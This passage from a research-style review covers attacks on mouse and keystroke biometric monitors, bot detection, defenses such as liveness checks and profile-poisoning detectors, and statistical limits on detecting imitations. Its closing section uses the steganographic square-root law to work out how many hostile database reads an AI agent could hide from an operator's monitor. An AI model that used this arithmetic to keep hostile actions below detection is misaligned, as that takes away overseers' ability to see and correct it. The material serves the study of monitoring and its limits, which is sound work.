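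| Monitor and dataset | Owner | Simple statistics | Learned imitation | Copy of the wrong design | Copy of the right design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Balabit | 59% | 62% | 38–54% | 69–70% | 92% |
| Network, Balabit | 70% | 32% | 55–69% | 34–41% | 82% |
| SVM, TWOS | 70% | 39% | 38–39% | 34–35% | 67% |
| Network, TWOS | 52% | 26% | 39–41% | 36–43% | 59% |

Imitating the owner worked better than attacking a copy of the wrong design in two of four comparisons, clearly against the network on Balabit and narrowly against the SVM on TWOS. The two methods were about even against the network on TWOS, and attacking the copy worked much better against the SVM on Balabit. Tan's team also concluded that simple statistics consistently do worse than either neural method, but their figures support this only against the network. Against the SVM on Balabit, simple statistics worked better than imitation.

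The imitation rates are lower than the 87.75% that Rahman's team reached with typing, but Tan and colleagues point out that even a perfect imitation of the owner would pass only about as often as the owner does. On Balabit, the best imitations passed 54% and 69% of the time, against 59% and 70% for the real owners, so they were almost as good as they could be. However, the monitors rejected so much genuine movement that a real service could hardly use them on single sequences. The gap between imitations and owners was wider on TWOS, where the recordings contained more errors, such as repeated events, which may have made the owners harder to learn from.

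Attacks on a copy have no such limit, because the attacker can aim for whatever the monitor accepts most readily. With a copy of the right design, the forgeries passed more often than the owner in three of the four cases. With the scaled Manhattan score, for example, a forgery that exactly matched the owner's average would score better than almost all of the owner's real samples. The attacker in this test also had data from the same group of people that the monitor was trained on. But with the same data and the wrong design, only 22% to 61% of forgeries passed, so knowing the design seems to have made most of the difference.

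The paper gives no acceptance rate for zero-effort impostors at the same settings, so it is hard to tell how much the forgers gained by imitating the owners. The rate was probably below the monitors' equal error rates, because these settings rejected more of the owners' movement than the equal-error settings would have. Lengthening the sequences from 50 recorded points to 100 did not help the monitors. It raised the average success of imitation by 4 to 14 percentage points on Balabit and changed it almost not at all on TWOS.

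In a replay attack, the attacker reuses recorded genuine behavior and so doesn't need to model the owner. *SCRAP* (Solano, López and colleagues, 2020) compared general-purpose attacks on machine learning with attacks that recombined genuine mouse input. The recombined input transferred better from one type of monitor to another and was harder to defend against. This fits Tan's results, in which attacking a copy of the monitor worked best when the attacker had guessed its design correctly, because an attacker who uses genuine movement doesn't need to guess the design.

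The group later extended the work to keyboards. López, Solano and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial attacks against mouse- and keyboard-based biometric authentication*, report success rates of up to 87% for the mouse and 86% for the keyboard. Their mouse data again came from Balabit and TWOS. Both figures are maximums, so they are not directly comparable with Tan's averages.

### Passing as a person

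Studies of human-versus-bot detection have used bots ranging from scripts that draw straight lines to neural networks trained on human movement. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020), from the group behind TypeNet, tested both extremes. Its human data came from the 58 people in the 2014 comparison of 17 detectors. Each person clicked eight buttons in a fixed order, and the monitor judged single movements from one click to the next. The study compared about 5,000 of these movements with 10,000 synthetic ones, half based on mathematical curves and half produced by a neural network.

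A hand usually makes a large push toward the target and then small corrections, so the monitor breaks the speed of each movement into overlapping strokes and computes 37 features from them. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each type of forgery and each of the eight movements. These classifiers were right 97% to 99.9% of the time against straight lines at constant speed, but accuracy fell as low as 88% against more realistic curves. Shorter movements caused more errors because they leave less room for acceleration and correction. The researchers also added six simpler features, such as duration and average speed, and trained one classifier on all eight movements and every type of forgery. That classifier was right 98.7% of the time from a single movement.

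The neural network's forgeries looked the most realistic, yet the classifiers caught them more easily than many of the curves, with accuracies of 97% to 99.9%. However, these classifiers had trained on output from the same network. A classifier trained only on human movement was right just 60% to 66% of the time against the full mix of forgeries. Acien's team also trained four classifiers on human movement and the network's output, but not on the curves. When tested on the curves, these classifiers were 57% to 90% accurate.

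*Detection of Advanced Web Bots by Combining Web Logs with Mouse Behavioural Biometrics* (Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues, 2021) tested a mouse monitor on a website with pages copied from Wikipedia. The simpler bots moved the mouse in straight lines between links, and the more advanced ones imitated some habits of a person reading. The monitor classified every session correctly when the bots were simple and 93% of sessions correctly when they were advanced.

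These figures come from only 15 human and 15 bot sessions, and the researchers produced the human ones. Accuracy dropped to 93% because the monitor mistook two people for bots. It caught all 15 advanced bots, but a monitor that misses 18% of such bots would still catch all 15 about one time in twenty. The monitor also did well from the first few page requests in a second round, which had 28 new people and used no person in both training and testing. The new visitors behaved in more varied ways, while the bots all came from one program and resembled each other.

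Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues ran a harder test the same year in *Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Generative Adversarial Networks*. They divided 27 people into three groups of nine, then trained the monitor on real movement from one group and forgeries modeled on the second. It caught 99.9% of new forgeries modeled on the second group, while wrongly flagging about 3% of human samples. When the researchers used the same method and settings to model forgeries on the third group, the monitor caught 45% of them on average, and between 14% and 69% depending on which group had which role.

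The only deliberate change here was whose movement the forger had learned from, and the monitor went from missing almost nothing to missing more than half. This also explains why learned forgeries looked weak in Acien's experiments, where the classifiers had trained on the same network they were tested against. However, the monitor in Iliou's test judged small pictures of cursor paths. The researchers did not have a bot perform the forged movements on a live page, where clicks and links would also have to make sense.

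In the same test on phones, where people drew digits on a touchscreen, the share of forgeries caught fell much less, from 99.5% to 93.7%. Iliou's team attributes this to people varying less in how they draw digits than in how they move a mouse around a website. But the phone monitors also had far more data, with 200 people in each group instead of nine and about 8,000 images instead of roughly 400. Either difference could explain the result, and nobody has separated their effects.

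Later forgeries have improved on these. Liu and Cui (2024) report in *DMTG* that their synthetic movement lowered the accuracy of bot recognition by an average of 4.75% to 9.73% compared with other generators. Such a drop from 98% would leave a monitor right roughly 88% to 93% of the time. That is still much better than guessing, but a busy website could not turn away visitors on that evidence alone.

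The most recent evaluation, *How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026), used data from two purpose-built websites. Its best monitor caught every synthetic movement. It also caught most replays of human movement recorded on the other site, because the two sites set tasks of different complexity. Catching replays recorded on the same site required comparing them with past sessions. The perfect score against synthetic movement warrants the same caution as the other perfect scores, because the monitor had learned from labeled examples.

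The amount of movement a monitor needs varies as much as its accuracy. Acien's monitor worked from one movement and Iliou's from about two page requests. The monitor in a master's thesis, *Identifying web bots using mouse dynamics*, needed at least 7.3 seconds of movement to catch 88% of bots, and one in ten of the visitors it flagged was human. Recognizing an individual can take longer. Samples averaged 18.5 seconds in the 2023 work on CAPTCHA farms, but 6.1 seconds was enough in the 2014 comparison when everyone performed the same task.

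### How the results compare with typing

The clearest repeated finding is that training data affects how well monitors detect forgeries. Stefan's typing monitor, Acien's classifiers and Iliou's mouse monitor all did very well against forgers whose output was in their training data. Accuracy often fell when Lotto's team changed the type of typing forgery, and Iliou's result is starker because the forgery method stayed the same. How much a monitor recovers after retraining on the new forgeries is a separate question.

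Recordings of the target also help the forger with both mouse and keyboard input. The rates from López and colleagues, 87% and 86%, are the closest thing to a direct comparison, and they suggest that reused genuine input is about equally dangerous for both. But each rate is a best result, and the two come from different people doing different things, so the close match may be a coincidence.

None of these mouse studies trained volunteers to move a mouse like somebody else, as Tey's team did with password typing. Tan's team also did not try forging an owner's movement from population statistics, since even their simplest attack used the owner's recordings. So it is unclear whether strangers' average movement would threaten a mouse monitor as much as average typing threatened Serwadda and Phoha's password monitors.

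The task matters more when forging mouse movement than when forging typing. A password has the same keys every time, so the forger only has to imitate the timing, but a cursor's path and timing both depend on the page. Fitts's law is one reason. Khan and colleagues describe another, Hick's law, which relates response time to the number of choices. Under Hick's law, a visitor should hesitate longer on a page with sixteen equally likely links (four bits of choice) than on a page with two (one bit). A forgery that suits one page may therefore look wrong on another, which is how the 2026 monitor caught replays from a different site. The same dependence can make the monitor less accurate, because people on an unfamiliar page may also stop resembling its training data.

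Devices add to the difficulty, because a cursor's speed in pixels per second depends on the screen, the mouse and its settings as well as the user's hand. The time a key is held down means the same thing on every machine, although typing data have other problems with clocks and keyboards. Acien's data were recorded only with mice, sampled 200 times a second, and the researchers left laptop trackpads for future work. Tan's team did not know the screen sizes in the Balabit dataset and had to estimate them from the farthest points the cursor reached.

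## How much did defenders win back?

Defenders have won back most of what they lost to forgers who have no data on the target, at least in the laboratory. They have won back much less against forgers who have samples of the target's typing, and hardly anyone has tested forgers who learn of the defense and change tactics.

### Training on forgeries

If a monitor fails because it was never trained on forgeries, the obvious remedy is to train it on some. In *BeCAPTCHA-Type*, DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2023) tried this with detectors that tell people from bots by their typing. Their human samples were sentences from the Aalto collection, cut to 30 keystrokes. They forged the same sentences in three ways, one using timing statistics for the whole population, one using statistics for each typist, and one using a neural network. They trained the detectors on between 20 and 500 people and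 tested them on different people.

A classifier trained only on human typing was right 43% to 56% of the time, which is about chance. A classifier of the same family that was also trained on forgeries was right 77% to 100% of the time, and it did best with the most training data. But in these tests, the same generator produced both the training and test forgeries.

DeAlcala's team then tested detectors on forgeries from a generator that was not used in their training. The table shows two detectors trained on the population-statistics forgeries. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other is an LSTM, a neural network that processes keystrokes in order. "Familiar" forgeries are of the kind used in training, and "unfamiliar" ones came from the neural network generator.

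| People in training | Random forest, familiar | Random forest, unfamiliar | LSTM, familiar | LSTM, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 84% | 53% | 48% |
| 100 | 98% | 68% | 76% | 66% |
| 500 | 100% | 51% | 100% | 99% |

When trained on data from 500 people, the random forest was nearly perfect on familiar forgeries but no better than chance on unfamiliar ones. It had done better on unfamiliar forgeries with less training data, probably because with more data it learned the quirks of one generator more exactly. An operator who tested it only on familiar forgeries would have concluded that the extra data made the monitor safer.

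The LSTM gave defenders their best result in this experiment, but it needed 7,500 forged sentences to do so, and with 300 its accuracy was about chance. Both generators came from the same team and were trained on the same typists, so their forgeries may share flaws that another forger's would not. The forgeries modeled on individual typists were the hardest to detect even when familiar, and the team did not include them in the test on unfamiliar forgeries.

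Stefan's monitor had caught nearly all of the bots it trained on, and the same experiment tested its design on forgeries from a generator it hadn't trained on. When DeAlcala's team retrained a classifier of that design on forgeries made from population statistics, it was right only 62% of the time on those made by a neural network. When they trained it on the neural network's forgeries and tested it on the statistical ones, it was right 98% of the time. Two generators are too few to establish that defenders should train on the most sophisticated forgeries they can make, and Lotto's team found no such rule.

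There is less evidence that defenses work for mouse movement. Tan and colleagues proposed a way to detect attacks that use a copy of the monitor, but it does not cover attacks that simply imitate the owner. *SCRAP* and its 2023 extension to keyboards also proposed countermeasures against recombined genuine input. This is harder to defend against because each piece of the forgery came from a person, so a monitor that learns to reject it may also reject real people.

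### Liveness detection

Face recognition systems often check that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. The equivalent for typing is a second stage that runs after the ordinary monitor and checks only whether a program generated the keystroke timings. The fullest account of this approach is González's doctoral thesis, *Generalización del modelado de cadencias de tecleo con contextos finitos* (2021). A later article, *Towards liveness detection in keystroke dynamics* (González, Calot and colleagues, 2022), is part of the same line of work.

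For each account, González's defender forges the owner's typing by several methods and trains a classifier to distinguish the forgeries from the owner's real sentences. González then tested each classifier on five kinds of forgery, including some it wasn't trained on. The tests used three typing datasets, one of them from people's everyday work.

When the forger had data only on other people, the most successful kind of forgery passed 0.8% to 1.7% of the time, depending on the collection. The classifier wrongly rejected 1.0% to 2.0% of the owners' sentences. According to González, comparable forgeries in earlier studies passed 1% to 3.5% of the time, so the improvement is modest, and the results come from different data. When the forger had the target's full typing history, the most successful kind of forgery passed 14% to 19% of the time.

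In the second result, the classifier let through about one in six samples from the most successful forgery method, even though that method had also produced 60% of the forged samples in its training data. This matters because nearly every other poor result so far could be explained by a monitor receiving unfamiliar input. González interprets the missed samples as too close to the owner's typing for the classifier's method to separate.

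In an earlier round of testing, forgeries that stayed very close to the owner's average typing fooled classifiers trained on more elaborate forgeries. The classifiers had learned that forgeries lie farther from the average than real samples do, so they rated typing that was too regular to be human as especially genuine. A simple distance score has the same weakness. González fixed the classifiers by adding forgeries of this kind to the training set, but this required someone to notice the problem first.

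The liveness stage is not designed to recognize the owner, so the ordinary monitor still has to catch human impostors. The liveness stage's false rejections also add to that monitor's. The stage offers no protection against replay, because replayed timings came from the owner. *Securing keystroke dynamics from replay attacks* (2019) proposes a separate remedy, in which the user's device and the service exchange a mixture of real and fake typing snippets to bait an attacker. The method greatly reduced the opportunity for replay in tests with four monitors and three datasets. It would presumably do little against spyware that records the victim's keys directly.

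### Motion sensors on phones

Defenders can also measure something harder to copy. A phone's accelerometer and gyroscope record how it shakes and tilts as the owner taps, and a monitor can use those readings along with the timings. Stanciu, Spolaor and colleagues (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Sensor-enhanced Keystroke Dynamics Against Statistical Attacks*, tested this on 20 students who typed two passwords on one model of phone. The forger knew the password and had statistics on the other students, but no data from the victim. The researchers also assumed the forger could reproduce any movement perfectly, which favors the attack.

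They tried 16 detectors. The table gives the lowest and highest equal error rates among them.

| What the monitor measured | Zero-effort test | Forgery from population statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Timing only | 8.5% to 10.2% | 31.5% to 50.6% |
| Motion only | 0.1% to 0.7% | 0.2% to 3.9% |
| Timing and motion | 0.1% to 0.9% | 0.2% to 14.9% |

Motion alone held up far better than timing alone. Adding timing to motion made some detectors much worse under attack, because the forger could match the timings and a good timing score offset a poor motion score. This happened only in detectors that treated all features alike. Those that gave more weight to the most informative features stayed below 1% with or without timing. A monitor that combines a strong signal with a forgeable one therefore has to limit how much the forgeable one can contribute.

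The test was too small to measure rates this low precisely. With about 20 samples of a password from each of 20 people, one genuine sample is about 0.25% of the total. The students also typed in a controlled setting, always with the phone held sideways, and people may move a phone differently on a bus.

A larger reservation is that Stanciu's team left out attackers with recordings of the victim, arguing that a system in that position is already beyond saving. Yet such attackers did the most damage to typing monitors. Spyware that can log keystrokes might also log motion, and the experiment did not test how well the sensors would hold up against an attacker with those recordings.

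### Longer samples and continuous checking

Requiring more typing reliably improves accuracy against ordinary impostors. In *Performance and Security Evaluation of Behavioral Biometric Systems*, a doctoral presentation, Wandji Piugie reports that the equal error rate fell as the monitor combined more passphrases, reaching 4.89% with five. On synthetic typing, the rate was 12.48%. This comparison is only suggestive, because it is unclear from the presentation whether the synthetic samples were used as impostors or replaced the whole dataset.

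Continuous checking ought to help for a different reason. The attacker has to pass every check, whereas at a login one success is enough. If a forgery has a 17% chance of passing González's liveness stage and the site allows five tries at login, at least one will pass about 61% of the time. With continuous checking, the chance of passing three times in a row is 0.5%.

Both calculations assume that each forgery passes or fails independently of the last, which is doubtful. A forger who has copied an owner well will probably keep passing on that account. Rahman's team attacked continuous monitors using stolen keystrokes, and Stanciu and colleagues give the resulting equal error rates as 43.0% to 96.5%. At the higher rate, the monitor accepts 96.5% of the forgeries and rejects the same share of the owner's samples, so more frequent checks would only lock the owner out sooner.

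### Profiles that follow their owner

People's typing changes, especially on a new password they are still learning. *Study of Intra- and Inter-user Variance in Password Keystroke Dynamics* cites work by Giot and colleagues on several public datasets, in which monitors trained on a first session made more errors in later ones. Many systems therefore update the user's profile with recently accepted samples. If a profile averages the last ten samples and its owner's inter-key time drops from 200 ms to 180 ms, the average reaches 180 ms after ten accepted samples at the new speed. But the profile would shift toward an impostor's typing in the same way if the monitor accepted the impostor's samples.

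A common safeguard is to set a stricter threshold for updating on a sample than for letting someone in, so the system accepts some samples without learning from them. *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2013) measured the drawbacks of this safeguard. The study used the Carnegie Mellon password data, which span eight sessions, and mixed in other people's samples so that impostors made up 30% to 80% of attempts.

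With a permissive update threshold, the profile missed fewer than 26% of the owner's samples and tracked the owner well. When impostors made at most half of the attempts, fewer than 10% of their samples got into the profile. Above that share, contamination grew from session to session and most of the benefit of updating disappeared. With a strict threshold, fewer than 0.1% of impostor samples got in, but the profile also missed at least 84% of the owner's. Accuracy was still slightly better than without updating.

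*Vulnerability of Adaptive Strategies of Keystroke Dynamics Based Authentication* (Mhenni, Migdal and colleagues, 2019) tested a keystroke monitor that updates its profile of the user against four types of attack on the WEBGREYC database: zero-effort attempts, spoofing, playback of recorded typing, and synthetic forgery. Playback and synthetic forgery raised the equal error rate most, particularly when attacks outnumbered genuine samples. Spoofing also did considerably more harm than zero-effort attempts. Attacks from a single user did more harm than attacks from several, probably because different people's samples partly cancel out in the profile.

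A monitor that updates its owner's profile from the samples it accepts can be gradually poisoned. The attacker starts with samples close to the owner's and moves away in steps small enough for the monitor to accept, until the profile fits somebody else. Giot and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which such an attack raised the equal error rates of several typing monitors from 9.9–18.9% to 19.1–63.6%. Giot and colleagues think this overstates the danger, because Wang's system learned from every sample it accepted. They may be right, but they tested their own strict threshold for updating only against people who were not imitating the owner, so neither experiment shows how well a strict update rule resists gradual poisoning.

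The best test of a countermeasure comes from face recognition. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, found that an attacker who knew the recognition network could poison a profile within ten samples in more than 70% of cases. The owner would hardly have noticed, because the system still accepted the owner's attempts. In earlier work by another team, the system kept only a few samples and discarded old ones, and after five poisoned samples it was rejecting more than 40% of the owner's attempts. Keeping old samples protects the owner from these rejections, but it also means the owner no longer gets them as a warning of the attack.

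Lovisotto's team noticed that poisoned updates all pull the profile the same way, while genuine variation is more scattered. For two successive updates, their detector takes the differences d₁ and d₂ between each new sample and the profile's center and computes

cos θ = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In typing terms, take a profile with a hold time of 100 ms and an inter-key time of 200 ms. Updates of 102 and 208 ms, then 103 and 212 ms, give differences of (2, 8) and (3, 12) and a cosine of 1, which is suspicious. If the second update were instead 96 and 201 ms, the difference would be (−4, 1) and the cosine 0.

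The detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned sample, but it was less accurate when genuine changes also had a consistent direction. Its equal error rate was about 7% for most kinds of variation and as high as 14% when the owner wore glasses, because glasses shift every image in much the same way. A typist who steadily speeds up would probably cause the same confusion, even though updating is meant to follow that kind of change. A safer option is to update only after some other proof of identity. Microsoft's Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password first, but this doesn't help if the attacker already has the password.

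### How to test a claim of robustness

A robustness figure means little unless readers are told what the attacker knew. The same liveness detector let through under 2% of forgeries from one attacker and up to 19% from another, and the attackers differed only in their access to the target's history. *Masterkey attacks against free-text keystroke dynamics and security implications of demographic factors* (Van hamme, Garofalo et al., 2023) separates attackers by whether they know the detector and whether they know about the enrolled users. González has published forgeries made at five levels of knowledge, from no data on the target, through as few as 100 keystrokes, to everything the target had typed before. Defenders can use these to plot how protection declines as more data leaks.

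The test should include forgeries from generators that were not used in training, preferably ones built by someone else. DeAlcala's random forest is an example of what a tester can otherwise miss. No typist should appear in both the training and test data, so that a detector cannot pass by memorizing which typists were human. A monitor for a single account has to train on its owner's sessions, so it should instead be tested on sessions recorded well after the training ones.

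An operator learns more from a detector's errors at a low false-alarm rate than from its overall accuracy. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time about both people and bots, and 100 of a website's 10,000 visitors are bots. It catches 99 of the bots but also flags 99 people, so half of its alarms are wrong. Laboratory tests usually contain equal numbers of people and bots, so this problem doesn't appear in their results. The operator needs to know how many forgeries the detector still catches when it may flag only one person in a thousand, and that figure is missing for all of the typing defenses above.

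Certification bodies do set limits of this kind. Wandji Piugie lists those of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards. The lower tier allows a false acceptance rate of at most 1% and a false rejection rate of at most 7%, while the higher tier allows at most 0.01% and 5%. The winner of the Keystroke Verification Challenge rejected about 12% of genuine desktop sentences at a false acceptance rate of 1%. Judged on one sentence at a time, it would miss even the lower tier's limits, although it was tested without any forgery.

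The relevant standard for attacks is ISO/IEC 30107, which covers attempts to fool a biometric system by what someone presents to its sensor. Its part on testing specifies a separate error rate for each type of attack, so that averaging in easy forgeries doesn't hide poor results on hard ones. It does not set a pass mark. The standard clearly covers someone imitating a colleague at the keyboard, but it is an awkward fit for a program that feeds invented keystrokes straight into a browser, because the program bypasses the sensor.

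None of these studies fully met the hardest requirement, which is to let the attacker respond to the defense. Stanciu's team tried many settings for their attack and reported the most damaging, and González reported the best of five kinds of forgery. Both are better than testing a single fixed attack, but neither forger studied the finished defense and then designed a new attack. Lovisotto's 99% also comes from an attack designed without the detector in mind. Defenses for language models suggest how much this can matter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them with attacks that adapted to each one. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

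## Can a good enough imitation be detected at all?

An imitation is impossible to detect only if it matches normal behavior exactly in everything the monitor records. A small mismatch may be undetectable in ten keystrokes and obvious in a thousand, so a slightly inaccurate imitation becomes easier to detect the longer the monitor watches. Statisticians have worked out how fast the evidence builds up, but most of their results assume a monitor with far more information than a real one has.

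### The most any monitor can achieve

Treat each session as a random draw. A normal source produces the record x with probability P(x), and an imitation produces it with probability Q(x). Whatever its design, a monitor comes down to a list A of the records it flags. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), the chance that a normal source produces a flagged record, and its detection rate is Q(A). (The false-alarm rate is the false rejection rate under another name, and the detection rate is one minus the false acceptance rate.)

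The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap between the two rates that any list can produce:

TV = max over A of [Q(A) − P(A)] = ½ × sum over x of |Q(x) − P(x)|

The best list contains the records that are likelier under Q than under P, because any other record would add more false alarms than detections. The factor of ½ is there because P and Q each add up to 1. Q's excess on the listed records therefore equals its shortfall on the rest, and the sum counts both. Since TV is the largest possible gap, every monitor obeys

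detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

Suppose a monitor records only whether a session was slow, medium or fast. Of people's sessions, 20% are slow, 50% medium and 30% fast. For an imitator, the figures are 10%, 50% and 40%. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. Flagging the fast sessions catches 40% of imitations and 30% of people, a gap of 10 percentage points, and no other rule achieves a wider one. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the same limit as an average error. If half of all sessions are imitations, every monitor is wrong at least ½(1 − TV) of the time, which is 45% here.

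There is a related limit on the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate f. The curve can't rise above f + TV, or above 1. The area under that ceiling is a sloping part of width 1 − TV plus a flat part of width TV:

AUC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived this bound for text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, but it holds for any two distributions. If the total variation distance (TV) between normal and imitated activity is 0.2, a monitor's AUC can be at most 0.68. Catching 90% of imitations with 1% false alarms requires a TV of at least 0.89.

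If P and Q are identical, TV is zero and every monitor flags imitations exactly as often as it flags normal sessions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with unapproved AI agents on company computers, uses the term "behavioural twins" for two programs that behave identically but have different identities. A detector that looks only at behavior has to treat them alike. Real agents and ordinary automation are close to being twins, but not exact ones. Tools that compile software, for example, start processes and open connections much as an agent does, but with different timing and volume. An agent may also show a link between the end of a model's response and the next command. A monitor that only counts commands would miss that link, so whether two programs are twins depends on what the monitor measures.

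An experiment can show that an imitation is detectable, but it can't easily show that one is undetectable. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) explains that if a classifier is right a fraction a of the time on equal numbers of real and imitated samples, the total variation distance (TV) between the two is at least 2a − 1. A forgery that beats a monitor isn't necessarily close to perfect, because the monitor may just be a poor classifier. If DeAlcala's test on unfamiliar forgeries was balanced, the random forest's 51% accuracy shows only that TV is at least 0.02, while the LSTM's 99% on the same forgeries shows that it is at least 0.98.

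### How small differences add up

Suppose that a person's hold times average 100 ms with a standard deviation of 10 ms, and that an imitator's average 102 ms with the same spread. The mismatch is 0.2 standard deviations. The average of n independent hold times has a standard deviation of 10/√n ms, and the best test puts its threshold halfway between the two averages, at 101 ms. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

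equal error rate = Φ(−0.2√n / 2) = Φ(−0.1√n)

| Keystrokes | TV of the whole record | Equal error rate | Imitations caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 46% | 2% |
| 25 | 0.38 | 31% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 16% | 37% |
| 400 | 0.95 | 2.3% | 95% |

A 2 ms error is almost worthless as evidence in one keystroke, but over 400 keystrokes, or 80 seconds at five keys a second, it is enough to detect the imitator.

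Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made the same point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replying to Sadasivan's team. The TV in the bounds is measured over the whole record. If the samples are independent and the two distributions differ at all, it approaches 1 as the record grows. As a rule of thumb, the monitor needs about 1/TV² samples, where TV is the distance for a single sample. In the example, that is about 157 keystrokes, which gives an equal error rate of about 10%. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, since Sadasivan's is about the effect of better imitations and Chakraborty's is about the effect of more evidence.

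But the observation time needed grows faster than the mismatch shrinks. If an imitator halves the mismatch to 1 ms, the monitor needs four times as many keystrokes, or 1,600, for the same 2.3%.

### When the assumptions fail

The table assumes that hold times follow a normal distribution, that keystrokes are independent, and that the monitor knows both distributions exactly.

Of these, the normal distribution matters least. Real hold times include some unusually long ones, but averages over many keystrokes are still close to normal. The shape of the distribution can even help the monitor. Suppose an imitator matches the average of 100 ms exactly but has a standard deviation of 8 ms instead of 10. Comparing averages will never reveal this, but a test of the spread has an equal error rate of about 6% after 100 keystrokes.

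Independence between keystrokes matters much more. A tired typist is slower on every key, so 400 keystrokes from one evening are not 400 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the average hold time varies from session to session with a standard deviation of 2 ms, for both the person and the imitator. The equal error rate after 400 keystrokes is then 31% instead of 2.3%, and more typing in the same session won't bring it below about 31%. The monitor needs data from more sessions, which fits TypeNet's finding that extra enrollment sequences helped more than longer ones. Schnell notes that, in general, a longer record can't hurt the best possible monitor, but its error may not shrink to zero.

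Dependence between keystrokes can also make an imitator easier to detect. If a person's hold times on successive keys rise and fall together, someone who imitates each key separately will match the hold times for each key but miss that pattern.

The third assumption fails in several ways. A real monitor has only examples of normal and imitated behavior. Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, worked out how this affects the number of observations needed for several broad families of distributions. If both distributions are known, about 1/TV² observations are enough. A monitor that has to learn them from examples can match that number only if it has enough examples to estimate each distribution with an error roughly as small as the difference between the two. Within limits, a monitor with half as many examples needs twice as many observations. *Kernel-Based Tests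 for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2023) found a similar trade-off with current algorithms on real data.

A monitor may also have the wrong Q. Suppose the operator expects imitators to be 2 ms too slow and flags any session of 400 keystrokes that averages more than 101 ms. An imitator who is 2 ms too fast averages 98 ms, six standard deviations below the threshold, and will almost never be flagged, despite being just as far from normal as the imitator the operator expected. Flagging deviations in either direction solves this problem and raises the equal error rate only from 2.3% to about 3.2%. But with a hundred features instead of one, there are too many directions to cover by hand, so designers train monitors on examples of forgery, and the monitor may learn only the directions in those examples. This is probably a large part of why Iliou's mouse monitor did so much worse when the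 forger learned from different people.

The distribution of normal behavior, P, also differs from person to person. Schnell says this of writing, and it is surely true of typing and mouse movement. Garland uses illustrative numbers to show the effect on false alarms; nobody has measured the overlap directly. Suppose that for a tenth of people, the total variation distance (TV) between their behavior and the machine's is only 0.05. A monitor that catches 80% of machines must flag those people at least 80% − 5% = 75% of the time, which alone produces false alarms on at least 7.5% of the whole population. If the operator instead allows at most 1% false alarms for each person, and the person most like the machine is at a TV of 0.05, the monitor can catch no more than 6% of machines. A monitor for one account avoids much of this problem because it can learn the owner's P.

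### Hiding in a long record

Steganography researchers, who study how to hide messages inside innocent-looking ones, have worked on the imitator's side of this problem for decades. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) starts with two prisoners, Alice and Bob, whose messages pass through a warden, Eve. Eve has to decide whether a message from Alice is ordinary or has hidden content. In a monitoring problem, Alice is the imitator, the hidden content is the hostile task, and Eve is the monitor.

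Cachin measures how well the message is hidden by relative entropy:

D = sum over x of P(x) × log₂[P(x)/Q(x)]

This is the average evidence, in bits, that an ordinary record gives in favor of P over Q. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, which Cachin calls perfect security. If Eve never accuses an innocent sender, she misses at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the hidden messages, so she misses at least half when D is one bit. Cachin also uses a standard result that processing a record can't increase D, so the choice of features may help a monitor find evidence but can't add to it.

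D adds up over independent observations. In the hold-time example, each keystroke contributes 0.029 bits, so 400 keystrokes contribute 11.5. Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies to AI-written text, gives an upper limit on TV when D is measured in bits: TV ≤ √(0.35 × D). To guarantee through this limit that no monitor's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ten percentage points, an imitator would have to keep D to about 0.029 bits for the whole session, which the imitator in the example reaches with the first keystroke.

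For small mismatches, D grows with the square of the mismatch. To keep total D constant over a record n times as long, the mismatch on each item has to shrink by a factor of √n, so the sum of the mismatches can grow only by a factor of √n. This is the idea behind the square-root law of steganography. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple version in which a payload of size m changes some of n independent bits. A detector can become arbitrarily accurate if m grows faster than √n, but every detector eventually does little better than guessing if m grows more slowly.

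The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that normally spends 10% of its requests reading a customer database. In 10,000 requests, the number of reads averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30 if the requests are independent. Adding 30 hostile reads shifts the count by one standard deviation, and the best test based on the count has an equal error rate of 31%. In a million requests, the standard deviation is 300, so the agent can hide 300 hostile reads equally well, only ten times as many in a hundred times as many requests. At its original rate it would make 3,000 hostile reads, and the operator could hardly miss the resulting shift of ten standard deviations.

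The law has some experimental support, at least in steganography. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested it on three real methods of hiding messages, and Ker reports that the detectors of the time followed it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the theory to sequences in which each item depends on the one before, which is closer to how an agent acts.

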